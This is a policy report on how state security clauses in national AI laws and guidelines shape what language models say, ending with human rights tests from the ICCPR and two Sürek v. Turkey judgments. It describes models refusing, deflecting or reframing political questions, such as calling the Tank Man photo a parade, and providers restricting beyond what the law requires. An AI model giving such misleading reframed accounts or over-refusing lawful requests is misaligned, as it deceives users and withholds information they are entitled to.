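# State Security Clauses in National AI Principles and the Meaning of Aligned Behaviour

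## Background: how a government's rule reaches a language model

Kimi is a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a user's request, developed by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, and it supplied a detailed plan. When they asked for help with the same activity in Chinese cities, Kimi declined and pointed the user to officially sanctioned channels.

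Chinese law may be part of the explanation, since it requires companies that offer such models to the public to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the law caused what they saw. A Chinese model also differs from an American one in its training data and in choices its developer made for other reasons, and their experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the law. A regulation passes through several steps before it affects a model's replies, and at each step someone can tighten the rule, loosen it or leave it out.

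### Clauses and the texts that contain them

A state security clause is a provision in a law, guideline or statement of principles that protects the sovereignty, security, unity or territorial integrity of the state. Many such clauses have little to do with what a model writes and instead cover matters such as where a country keeps its data or who may buy its chips. A clause affects a model's answers directly when it leads to an output rule, which is a requirement about what a model may, must or must not say. Output rules usually bind the provider, the company that develops the model or offers it to the public.

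Whether a provider must comply depends on the kind of text a government issues. Statements of principles set out aims but are not binding. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, one of the examples in the Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, give high-level advice on fairness, privacy and accountability. Guidelines are also voluntary but give more practical detail, as Singapore's governance framework for AI models does. Binding rules, such as China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services and the European Union's AI Act, carry legal consequences.

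Technical standards turn a general duty into something an engineer can check. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the scope clause in a draft of the standard, it covers training data, model safety and the provider's safety measures. Providers are to use it to assess their own services, and the supervising authority can use it as a reference. This second use gives the standard some force whatever its formal status, since a provider that needs approval has good reason to prepare for the test its regulator is likely to apply. In its summary of the standard, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace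 their models so fast.

An output rule may keep a model from fully helping a user, through refusal, deflection or reframing. A model refuses when it says explicitly that it will not answer or help. It deflects when it withholds help without saying so, for example by answering a request for a petition with a polite paragraph about official channels. It reframes when it answers the question but adopts the state's account or leaves out what contradicts it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes the "Tank Man" photograph, taken in Beijing in 1989, as a military parade.

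A user who is refused knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent, confident description of a parade gives no such warning. Software that searches replies for refusal phrases will also miss such a description, which is why Yang and colleagues score refusal and state-aligned framing separately. Deflection causes a milder version of this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that an audit that counts only explicit refusals will make a deflecting model look more helpful than it is.

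### Where a model's behaviour is set

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) divides the control of a model's behaviour into three stages. The computing costs in the table are Ball and Hackemann's estimates.

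| Stage | Who can change it | Computing cost | Does a downloaded copy carry the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The developer, before training begins | Very high | Yes |
| Training after the first phase | The developer, and anyone who holds the weights | Moderate to high | Yes, until someone retrains or edits the copy |
| Controls while the model runs | Whoever operates the service | Negligible to moderate | No |

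In the first phase, pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They clean the text beforehand by removing duplicates and personal information, blocking whole websites, and discarding pages that contain too many words from a list. Trained classifiers catch material that the word lists miss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the data for its downloadable gpt-oss models for safety, removing harmful content and above all hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Developers can filter political content in the same way. Ball and Hackemann cite reporting by the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies remove "problematic" information at this stage. A model cannot produce information absent from this text unless later training or the user's own message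 supplies it.

Governments can also affect this stage by publishing a great deal, without giving anyone an order, even when a model's provider has no obligation to them. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that looked for traces of Chinese state-coordinated media in Western models. Several versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. Reproducing a phrase is weak evidence of having absorbed a viewpoint, but Liu and colleagues cite research in which exposure to state media shifted a model towards more favourable portrayals of the leaders and institutions that those media promote.

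A model fresh from pre-training continues text; it does not reliably follow instructions. Further training turns it into an assistant, and here the developer has more direct ways to shape its conduct:

- Human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that this second model scores highly. Whoever picks and briefs the people doing the comparing has a good deal of influence over the result.
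- Written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a list of principles guides the criticism and revision of draft answers, and the preferences that come out of this feed the next round of training. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason over a set of policies before it replies. Rewriting a principle takes less work than collecting thousands of fresh human judgments.
- Lists of questions to refuse. China's internet regulator reportedly requires providers to prepare several thousand prompts that a model must decline, and by Ball and Hackemann's account about half of them concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

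Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that later training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the pre-training text was never neutral, so later training is not a filter over a neutral core. Restrictions learned in later training are therefore present wherever the weights are used.

These restrictions are not permanent, but researchers disagree about how easily they can be removed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, is the best-studied case. Lin describes groups that retrained it on factual answers to questions it had previously suppressed, and others that found and removed the weights most closely tied to censorship. Both methods produced models that refused less and kept most of their ability. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports a similar result from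 the company CTGT, whose model, derived from a DeepSeek one, produced an answer stating that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's restrictions carried over to models distilled from it, meaning models trained to imitate its output. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues examined models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance.

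Some of this disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. Colville and colleagues looked for slanted answers as well as refusals, and report that versions of DeepSeek that developers had "uncensored" still gave guided replies. Teaching a model to stop refusing appears to be easier than removing its point of view. Their study is qualitative, however, so it gives little idea of how often an ordinary user would meet the problem.

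Run-time controls affect a model's output without changing its weights. The operator of a service can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. It can also install filters that check the user's request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does. Journalists at the *Financial Times* saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced on the screen by a refusal, apparently because of a filter on answers. An operator can change such controls immediately and at almost no cost, sometimes with unwanted results. Ball and Hackemann trace abrupt shifts in the politics of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to edits of its system prompt. Grok gave antisemitic replies after one edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

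Filters can also be crude. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions about company reports. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a large state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Such refusals were rare (18 in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers) and depended on both the model and how it was accessed.

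Downloading the weights does not include any of these controls. OpenAI warns in its model card that developers who use gpt-oss may need to rebuild the protections that surround the models in OpenAI's own products. It also acknowledges that after release it cannot add safeguards to a copy or revoke access to it. Just Security makes the same point about Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot AI, whose weights nobody can recall once they are on someone else's server. A government that orders a new filter can therefore change the provider's own app quickly, but existing copies keep running unchanged.

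Outsiders can sometimes infer which stage produced a non-answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model composes itself. An error or a canned reply suggests a guardrail outside the model. A composed refusal comes from the model's own text generation, but it may not be censorship, since some replies in that study said only that the model had no information about the politician in question. These clues are limited for closed models, and Lin considers the line between weights and filters impossible to observe from outside.

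### Five routes from government to provider

Legislation is only one way a government can influence these stages. The Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, published a taxonomy of government interventions on 21 October 2025. It lists five types and traces each through the infrastructure, development and deployment of AI.

"Hard" governance, the Global Network Initiative's term for binding rules, includes laws, regulations and court rulings. China's Interim Measures, for example, make developers liable for what their models generate. "Soft" governance covers non-binding standards and principles such as Australia's. Governments also use investment, funding some models and not others. Several Latin American countries are working together on Latam-GPT, which is meant to capture the region's cultures and language. Governments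 are also large customers, so they can influence models through procurement. A US executive order of July 2025 restricts federal contracts to AI systems free from "top-down ideological bias", a phrase that nobody has yet defined in a way a company could test. Finally, governments apply informal pressure, as when Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias.

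These routes often operate together. Moonshot AI must satisfy China's rules on generated content if it wants to offer Kimi to the Chinese public, and Colville and colleagues list it among the companies that have taken money from Chinese state entities in recent years. Some routes are easier for outsiders to examine than others. A lawyer can read a regulation and, in some countries, challenge it, whereas a telephone call from an official may leave no trace except a change in the model's answers, which do not show who asked for it.

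### The usual definition of alignment

Many of the techniques described above come from AI alignment, a field that set out to keep AI systems from doing harm. *AI Alignment* (2023), a widely cited survey, defines alignment in the usual way, as the effort to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values".

A user's intentions and human values can differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats building a system that does what its user intends as a different goal from building one that acts on human values, and notes that instructions will not always be enough. A system that works much faster than people can direct it has to make sound decisions by default, but the field has said little about where those defaults come from. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with values and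 found that most never define "values". The papers rely instead on "preferences", which in practice often means a choice between two answers.

Alignment is usually defined in terms of human intentions and values, without specifying whose. In practice, each model has an alignment target, which consists of the intentions, values or rules it is trained to follow and the party that chose them. That party might be the user, the provider or a government. Ball and Hackemann argue that the same methods would work equally well for a censor.

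## What sovereignty and state security mean in national AI texts

In a national AI text, the words "national security" may exempt some activities from a law, justify spending on domestic data centres, or give an official grounds to fine a company over a paragraph of text.

State security clauses have four functions:

- Exemption. The clause takes the state's own military, intelligence or security uses of AI out of the rules that bind everyone else. It removes duties, so there is nothing to penalise.
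- National control. The clause seeks domestic control of data, computing or models. It binds public bodies, operators in sensitive sectors and companies that want state support, and a company that falls short usually loses a contract or a subsidy.
- Prohibited output. The clause forbids content that threatens the state. It binds providers, users or both, on pain of fines, suspension or prosecution.
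- Required output. The clause obliges a model to support the state, or values that the state has declared its own. It binds the provider, who may lose a licence or an official status.

Only prohibitions and requirements on output regulate what a model says, and a provider can satisfy prohibitions more easily than requirements by having the model refuse to answer. A model that refuses to discuss a protest cannot break a ban on inciting one. If the model must uphold certain values, however, an assessor can object to an answer's tone or omissions, and perhaps to a refusal as well. One law can contain several of these clauses, so classifying whole laws by their titles or preambles is misleading.

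### Exempting the state's own uses

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and it would cover an army's translation model if a civilian immigration office later used it. The exclusion does not apply to a chatbot offered to the public, so a defence ministry cannot use it to stop such a chatbot from discussing the army. It does mean that citizens cannot rely on the Act's safeguards when an intelligence service uses its own model to sort through their messages.

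The Act has one rule under which public security could affect a model's answers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include foreseeable harm to public security and fundamental rights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider may well respond by training its model to refuse to give instructions for making a bomb. The rule requires providers to manage risk, but the Act does not list political statements that a model must avoid.

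The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it rather than companies. A party need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and must respect democratic institutions. A state can therefore leave its security services out of the convention without releasing them from its other human rights obligations. The convention provides for no fines and relies on reports by governments and a conference of the parties.

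The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026, has a similar exemption. It excludes activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes", according to the translation on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has no general exemption, but it excuses "special state bodies", which include the intelligence services, from supplying data to the national AI platform.

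### Control of data, computing and models

The chapter of Vietnam's AI law with "national AI sovereignty" in its title deals with infrastructure, not limits on speech. The state is to invest in computing capacity, shared data and language models for Vietnamese and the country's minority languages. Important applications in essential sectors, listed by the prime minister, must run on national infrastructure "to ensure safety, security, and controllability". According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), a decree in force since 1 May 2026 adds detail on infrastructure, data and technological sovereignty. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the government dropped a local operations requirement that had been in the February consultation draft.

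All of this affects who makes the choices, though it doesn't dictate what a model writes. The prime minister also issues a list of datasets for AI development in essential sectors, giving priority to subjects including culture, language and administrative procedures. A model that the state pays for and trains on data from such a list will reflect official choices, even if no official has banned any statement.

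Russia controls both technology and content through the same law. The national AI strategy, which President Putin approved in 2019 and amended in 2024, lists technological sovereignty among its principles, alongside the protection of human rights and freedoms. The Duma passed an AI bill on 8 July 2026, and the president signed it later that month, as Interfax reported in *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) identifies it as Federal Law No. 243-FZ and stresses that it covers only large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that have at least a billion parameters and serve as a base for other software.

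The law creates two privileged categories of AI model. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026), a "sovereign" model consists entirely of components made by a Russian developer, while a "national" model may include foreign components if they carry an open licence. Both must come from a Russian legal entity and process requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the June revision dropped an earlier draft's requirement to train such models only on Russian data. A market source quoted there expected the state bank Sberbank's model to count as sovereign and the technology company Yandex's as national.

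Because open components are allowed, a Russian "national" model may be built on weights that a Chinese company trained to satisfy Chinese rules. The law firm Denuo points out that Russian businesses often build on open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese. If some of the restrictions trained into those weights survive further training, as they have in some models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the Russian model will have them.

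Foreign models remain legal in Russia, but the government may specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The bill's explanatory note refers mainly to state information systems, though Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be broader. They expected the main provisions to start on 1 September 2026 and the government's power to reserve uses for these models to start on 1 March 2027, with some existing systems exempt until September 2032. Another law firm, Pepeliaev Group, gives March 2027 as the planned start for all the rules on sovereign and national models.

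### Forbidding outputs that threaten the state

Vietnam's AI law bans some dangerous content directly and also imposes a general duty to obey all other laws. Article 7 forbids developing, providing, deploying or using AI for the purpose of "creating or disseminating falsified content capable of causing serious harm to national security". This ban is fairly narrow, since the content must be false and the potential harm serious. But the same article forbids developing or using AI to commit any act that other laws prohibit, and those laws are much broader.

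The most important of these texts is the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity 2025, No. 116/2025/QH15* (2025), in force since 1 July 2026. It bans "propaganda against the State" online, including defaming the administration and insulting leaders or national heroes. It also bans distorting history, denying revolutionary achievements, undermining "the great national unity bloc", and inciting large gatherings that cause disturbances or obstruct the authorities. Many of these offences do not require the statement to be false.

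It is uncertain how far this applies to a chatbot's ordinary replies. The AI law's ban depends on purpose, so a company that offers a general assistant can reasonably argue that it did not build the assistant for propaganda. A user who asks for a leaflet has a weaker case. The cybersecurity law covers posting or disseminating information in cyberspace, which may or may not include a reply that only one person reads.

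In August 2026 Vietnam's government issued two decrees that make the question more pressing. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) sets fines of 10 to 20 million dong for sharing "untruthful content about national sovereignty, security and national defense" that affects security and order. Organisations pay double, up to 40 million dong (about $1,500). Sharing "unverified information related to history and revolutionary traditions" carries a fine of 5 to 10 million dong for individuals. The decree also sets a fine for failing to put in place measures to prevent, detect, block or remove unlawful content. If a company fails to act after an official request, the authorities can suspend its operations for one to three months.

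The other decree, the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 328/2026/ND-CP prevention and combat of fake news and false information* (2026), defines fake news as information that is "untrue or only partly true" and infringes national security, reputation, social order or somebody's lawful interests. The most serious grade includes information that damages the reputation of the Communist Party or the state. Once an agency has decided that a statement is fake, it must label it within 24 hours and ask online services to look for similar material and block, remove or flag it. The labelling rule expressly covers information generated by AI. The decree cites the AI law as one of its legal bases, so officials may come to read "falsified content" in that law as including content that is "only partly true". Summaries by language models often contain a mistake, and on that reading a single error could make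 a critical but otherwise accurate answer count as falsified.

Some rules on territory are quite concrete. VietNamNet's *Sharing press articles without permission could trigger $1,200 fines in Vietnam* reports that posting maps of Vietnam that do not show national sovereignty fully or accurately may bring penalties. An engineer can test whether a model that draws maps follows this rule, unlike a rule against "undermining the great national unity bloc".

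Kazakhstan's law relies almost entirely on references to other legislation. President Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025, and Mammadov (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* that it took effect in January. None of its seven principles mentions sovereignty, and Article 9 makes human beings and their "lives, rights, and freedoms" the highest value in creating and operating AI. Judged by its principles, the law is among the most liberal texts in this group.

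Three other provisions of Kazakhstan's AI law tie the output of AI systems to the rest of the country's legislation. Under Article 11, the results of AI systems "must comply with the legislation of the Republic of Kazakhstan". Article 21 makes the system's owner or holder responsible for this. Article 17 prohibits systems with any of several "functional capabilities", including creating and distributing results that Kazakh law forbids. The country's criminal code punishes public calls to violate its territorial integrity, so a state security clause from outside the AI law also restricts what a model may write. Read literally, the ban on capabilities would cover nearly every language model, because nearly every one can be prompted to produce an illegal sentence. The authorities presumably do not intend that, but the text contains no milder test, such as whether the owner took reasonable precautions.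 Auditors must check for prohibited capabilities when an owner applies to put a high-risk system on an official list of trusted systems.

The law is even vaguer about penalties, because Article 30 leaves them to other laws and it is unclear who would be penalised. Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, notes that the law does not properly distinguish between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local firm that integrates its model and the Kazakh company that owns the finished system. Some politicians want the law to do more. In Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control*, a member of parliament complains that chatbots popular with young people lack "our national values and worldview foundations" and calls this a matter of national security. She is describing a required-output rule, which the enacted law does not contain.

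### Requiring a model to support the state's values

Russia's new law has such a rule, but only for providers that seek a privileged status. A sovereign or national model must comply with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and the government must approve a procedure for checking compliance. That procedure will matter more than the phrase. Officials could test whether a model insults the listed values when provoked, which would amount to another prohibition on output. They could also ask it about the family or the Second World War and mark it down for a neutral answer.

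The values come from a presidential decree of November 2022. Its list includes patriotism, service to the Fatherland, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples, along with human dignity and human rights and freedoms. A developer whose model is asked about conscientious objection to military service can find support for either side in the list, which does not rank its entries.

Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that outsiders have misread Russia's AI rules as ordinary regulation. Drawing on *Military Thought*, the Russian defence ministry's journal, the article traces the "traditional values" campaign to the Kremlin's response to the Bolotnaya protests of 2011–2012. It argues that Russian strategists have treated the formation of values and collective identity as a security battlefield since at least 2014, and that AI rules belong to the same effort as the sovereign internet and information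 operations abroad. This is a plausible explanation of the vocabulary but a weaker prediction of what the law does. The article appeared in May 2026, before a revision dropped the Russian-data requirement, and the enacted law leaves ordinary foreign models available.

A provider that ignores the values test loses the status and its benefits, which may include money, property, guarantees and information from the government. These benefits could be a strong inducement in a market as small as Russia's. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) reports $70.7 million of venture investment in Russian AI in 2025, far too little to train many large models. China's required-output rule goes further, because the Interim Measures oblige providers to uphold "core socialist values" whether or not they seek state support.

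### Principles with no output rule

Other texts mention loyalty to the state but set no requirements for a model's answers. *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, a voluntary document from Malaysia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, links seven principles of responsible AI to the Rukun Negara, a declaration of national values that Malaysia proclaimed in 1970. One of those values is "Loyalty to King and Country". The guidelines pair it with transparency and derive from it a call for AI applications that "safeguard national security and the public interest". Developers are to pursue this goal within legal and ethical frameworks, but the passage gives no instruction about what a chatbot may say about the King. The discussion of the next two values refers to the fundamental liberties in the Federal Constitution.

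The guidelines also stress that the constitution is supreme, but this settles only some conflicts. Malaysia's constitution protects free speech but lets parliament restrict it in the interest of the federation's security, so a developer who consults it still faces the conflict between speech and security.

The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022) sets out eight principles: fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, robustness, human-centred design, sustainability and privacy. None of them mentions the state. The document is non-binding and applies only to systems that make or inform significant decisions, so it has little to do with casual conversation. It recognises that principles can conflict and advises organisations to "identify, evaluate, document and communicate these trade-offs". The lack of a state clause does not mean that a chatbot in the UAE can say whatever it likes,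 because, as in Kazakhstan, the relevant rule is outside the AI text. The country's 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who publish material online with the aim of harming the state's reputation.

Vietnam has an ethics framework separate from its AI law. The framework's four statutory principles cover safety, human and citizens' rights, happiness and prosperity, and innovation. According to Conventus Law, it applies directly to AI in public administration and public services, while other organisations are only encouraged to follow it.

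### The texts compared

The table lists these instruments alongside three from countries with a longer history of content rules: China's Interim Measures, the Indian law the government uses to order websites blocked, and the American executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy.

| Country or body | Instrument | Binding? | Wording on the state | Wording on individual rights | Which prevails? | Conduct required of a model |
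|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Yes | Excludes uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | "high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" | The Act's protections, outside the excluded uses | None on political content |
| Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI (2024) | On states that ratify | Parties may leave out "national security interests" | Consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Human rights law still governs the activities left out | None |
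| Vietnam | AI Law (2025) | Yes | "national interests, public interests, and national security" | "human rights, privacy", in the same list | No rule | No falsified content that could seriously harm national security; no use for unlawful acts |
| Kazakhstan | AI Law (2025) | Yes | No sovereignty principle | "lives, rights, and freedoms" are "the highest value" | Rights, in principle | Results must comply with all Kazakh law |
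| Russia | AI strategy (2019, amended 2024) | On state bodies, as policy | Technological sovereignty | Protection of human rights and freedoms | No rule | None |
| Russia | Federal Law No. 243-FZ (2026) | Yes; values test only for models seeking a status | "Sovereign" and "national" models | None in the conditions for the status | No rule | Compliance with Russian law and traditional values |
| Malaysia | National AI guidelines | No | "Loyalty to King and Country", tied to national security | Liberties in the Federal Constitution | The constitution, which protects both | None in the passage on loyalty |
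| United Arab Emirates | AI ethics principles (2022) | No | None in the eight principles | Fairness, privacy, human values | No rule; document the trade-off | None concerning the state |
| China | Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | State power, national unity, social stability | Lawful rights and interests of others | No rule | Avoid banned content; uphold "core socialist values" |
| India | Information Technology Act, section 69A | Yes | "sovereignty and integrity of India" | None in the section itself | Courts decide under the constitution | None for models as such; services block content on order |
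| United States | Executive order on federal AI purchases (2025) | On federal agencies | Allows exceptions for national security systems | No list of rights | No rule | Models sold to agencies should be truthful and ideologically neutral |

Strong language about the state in a national AI text is a poor guide to what a model has to do. Malaysia's guidelines invoke loyalty to the King but set no rules for model output. Kazakhstan's law puts the individual first, yet it makes someone responsible for all unlawful output.

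### Unranked interests and the cost of saying too much

Article 4 of Vietnam's AI law commits everyone to guarantee human rights, privacy, national interests, public interests and national security, without ranking them. A legislator may find this sensible, since most activities threaten none of these interests and courts can work out priorities as hard cases arise. But a provider has to set priorities in advance, for millions of conversations, by writing a policy or training a model. If a user asks for a critical history of the Communist Party, the user's rights favour an answer but the state's interests may count against it, and the provider must guess which an official would put first.

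The decree's fines favour withholding an answer when the provider is unsure whether it is lawful, assuming the decree covers chatbot replies at all. Suppose an answer is worth b to the provider, an official will find it unlawful with probability p, and such a finding costs the provider F. Answering is worthwhile only if p × F is less than b. The top fine for an organisation that shares untruthful content about sovereignty is about $1,500, so if an answer is worth one cent, p would have to be below one in 150,000. These numbers are illustrative. The decree sets no fine for withholding a lawful answer, so a provider that does so risks only the user's annoyance.

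Real providers have reasons not to follow this arithmetic fully. Officials will never see most answers. The highest fine for an organisation under the cybersecurity part of the decree is 200 million dong, around $7,600, which is negligible for a large foreign company. Suspension is a more serious threat, but the rules on blocking content allow it only after a company has failed to meet an official demand. Customers also leave a model that refuses too much. A small Vietnamese company that depends on its ministry's goodwill is more exposed than OpenAI and is likely to be more cautious.

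The easiest precautions for a provider are crude. It can filter out certain names and subjects altogether, which blocks a student's question as well as an agitator's, or it can train the model to deflect. Both protect the provider better than trying to work out case by case which criticism the law allows. A careful company will restrict more when the clause is vaguer, so its model can end up more restrictive than the law requires, even though no official asked for that.

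Kazakhstan's AI law puts human rights and freedoms at the top of its hierarchy, which ought to help a user when a system refuses to answer. But the law attaches no specific remedy to that principle for refusals, although it does specify who is responsible when an output breaks the law. Users can obtain an explanation of results that affect their rights, within the terms of the user agreement. A user who is refused an answer may have a better argument under Article 2, which gives ratified international treaties precedence over the AI law. Kazakhstan has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has its own test for when a state may restrict speech to protect itself.

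## When human rights law lets a state restrict speech to protect itself

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty whose parties include Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Russia, India and the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", so it covers readers as well as speakers.

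Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict freedom of expression only if the restriction passes a three-part test. It must be set out in law. It must serve one of the aims the article lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must also be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. National unity and territorial integrity are not on the list, so a government that wants to protect them has to show a threat to national security or public order.

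### How the test works

Most of the detail comes from *General comment No. 34* (2011), in which the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explains how it reads Article 19. Its reading does not bind states as the treaty does, but lawyers and UN bodies give it a lot of weight.

To count as a law, a rule must be public and precise enough for people to know what they may say, and it cannot give officials unlimited discretion. Vietnam's ban on undermining "the great national unity bloc" meets these requirements poorly. A phone call from an official to a provider meets them even less well, since it may have no legal basis.

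A government can nearly always satisfy the requirement of a listed aim by citing national security. Necessity is usually harder to show. The state must describe the precise threat, establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat", and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The UN Human Rights Committee judges these points for itself and does not allow states a "margin of appreciation", the latitude some courts give a government in assessing its own circumstances.

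The Committee gives political speech particular protection. It considers all public figures, including heads of state, open to criticism, and says states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration. Punishing a journalist or publisher solely for criticising the government or its political system can never be a necessary restriction, and a state may not ban a website from publishing material solely because it may be critical of either. The Committee also rejects general bans on mistaken opinions about the past. Vietnam's rules against defaming the administration and denying revolutionary achievements are therefore very hard to defend under the Covenant.

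The Committee accepts that states may have laws on treason, sedition and encouraging terrorism, provided they define and apply them carefully. But in a South Korean case, it found that national security did not justify restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute and a call for a national strike. A state cannot treat a call for collective action as a security threat merely because many people might act on it.

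The Global Network Initiative applies the same test to AI and recommends that limits on a model's outputs focus on illegal content. It expects training data controls meant to restrict what a model can say to have disproportionate effects, and it warns that retraining is difficult, which makes such harm hard to undo. The advice about illegal content helps only where the law itself passes the test, since a government can make almost any criticism illegal.

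Duties to uphold official values are hard to justify under Article 19(3). China's Interim Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values", which are not among the aims the article lists, and it is difficult to say what threat a neutral answer about those values would pose.

### When speech threatens national security

A "direct and immediate connection" still leaves room for argument, which ARTICLE 19's *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996) try to narrow. ARTICLE 19, a free speech organisation, worked with a South African legal centre to convene the experts who adopted the principles on 1 October 1995. According to the Press Council of South Africa's *The Johannesburg Principles and freedom of expression*, there were 36 experts, and the principles are not binding, though UN experts often cite them.

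Under Principle 6, a government may punish expression as a threat to national security only if it can demonstrate that:

- the speaker intends to incite imminent violence;
- the expression is likely to incite such violence;
- there is a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the violence or its likelihood.

The principles treat territorial integrity as a security interest only when a state protects it "against the use or threat of force". A peaceful campaign for independence does not threaten territorial integrity in this sense, even if it is likely to succeed. Governments also may not invoke national security to protect themselves from embarrassment or "to entrench a particular ideology", and they may not suppress information merely because a banned organisation issued it.

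Principle 23 may matter more for language models. It rules out prior censorship on national security grounds except in an officially declared emergency that threatens the life of the country. An output rule often works as prior censorship, because a filter or a trained refusal stops the text before anyone can read it. ARTICLE 19 and its experts were writing before chatbots existed, and they probably would not have wanted to protect every automated answer. Read literally, though, the principle would bar most output rules that states now impose in the name of security.

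### Two Kurdish cases decided on the same day

The European Convention on Human Rights gives governments more room to restrict speech. Article 10(2) names "territorial integrity" among the interests for which a state may do so, if the restriction is "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society". The Strasbourg court that applies the Convention also allows states a margin of appreciation. Turkey is a party to the Convention, but Russia ceased to be one in 2022.

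Two judgments of 8 July 1999 show how far invoking territorial integrity helps a state justify restricting speech. Both concerned Kamil Tekin Sürek, the main shareholder of the company behind a weekly review in Istanbul. Turkish courts had convicted him under a 1991 anti-terrorism law that banned propaganda "aimed at undermining the territorial integrity of the Republic of Turkey", whatever the speaker's methods or intention. At the time, the Turkish army was fighting the PKK, an armed Kurdish organisation, in south-east Turkey.

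In one case, the review had printed two readers' letters about the conflict. They called the security forces "the fascist Turkish army" and "the TC murder gang" (TC stands for the Turkish Republic) and accused them of massacres. In *Sürek v. Turkey (No. 1)* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 10. It read the letters as "an appeal to bloody revenge" that presented violence as justified self-defence. One letter also named people, exposing them to possible attack. The judges considered such writing capable of inciting more violence in a region where the fighting had already killed many people. They also noted that the fine was relatively modest.

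The other case concerned an interview with the PKK's second-in-command and a joint statement by four illegal socialist organisations demanding that Kurds be free to establish a separate state. The PKK leader promised that the war would go on "until there is only one single individual left on our side". In *Sürek and Özdemir v. Turkey* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights did find a violation. It took the leader's words as evidence of his resolve, which readers had an interest in knowing about, and found nothing in the joint statement that incited violence. It held that the Turkish authorities had paid too little attention to the public's right to hear another perspective on the conflict, however unpalatable they found it. The Court also counted the penalties against Turkey, since the authorities had seized copies of the review and the editor had received a six-month prison sentence.

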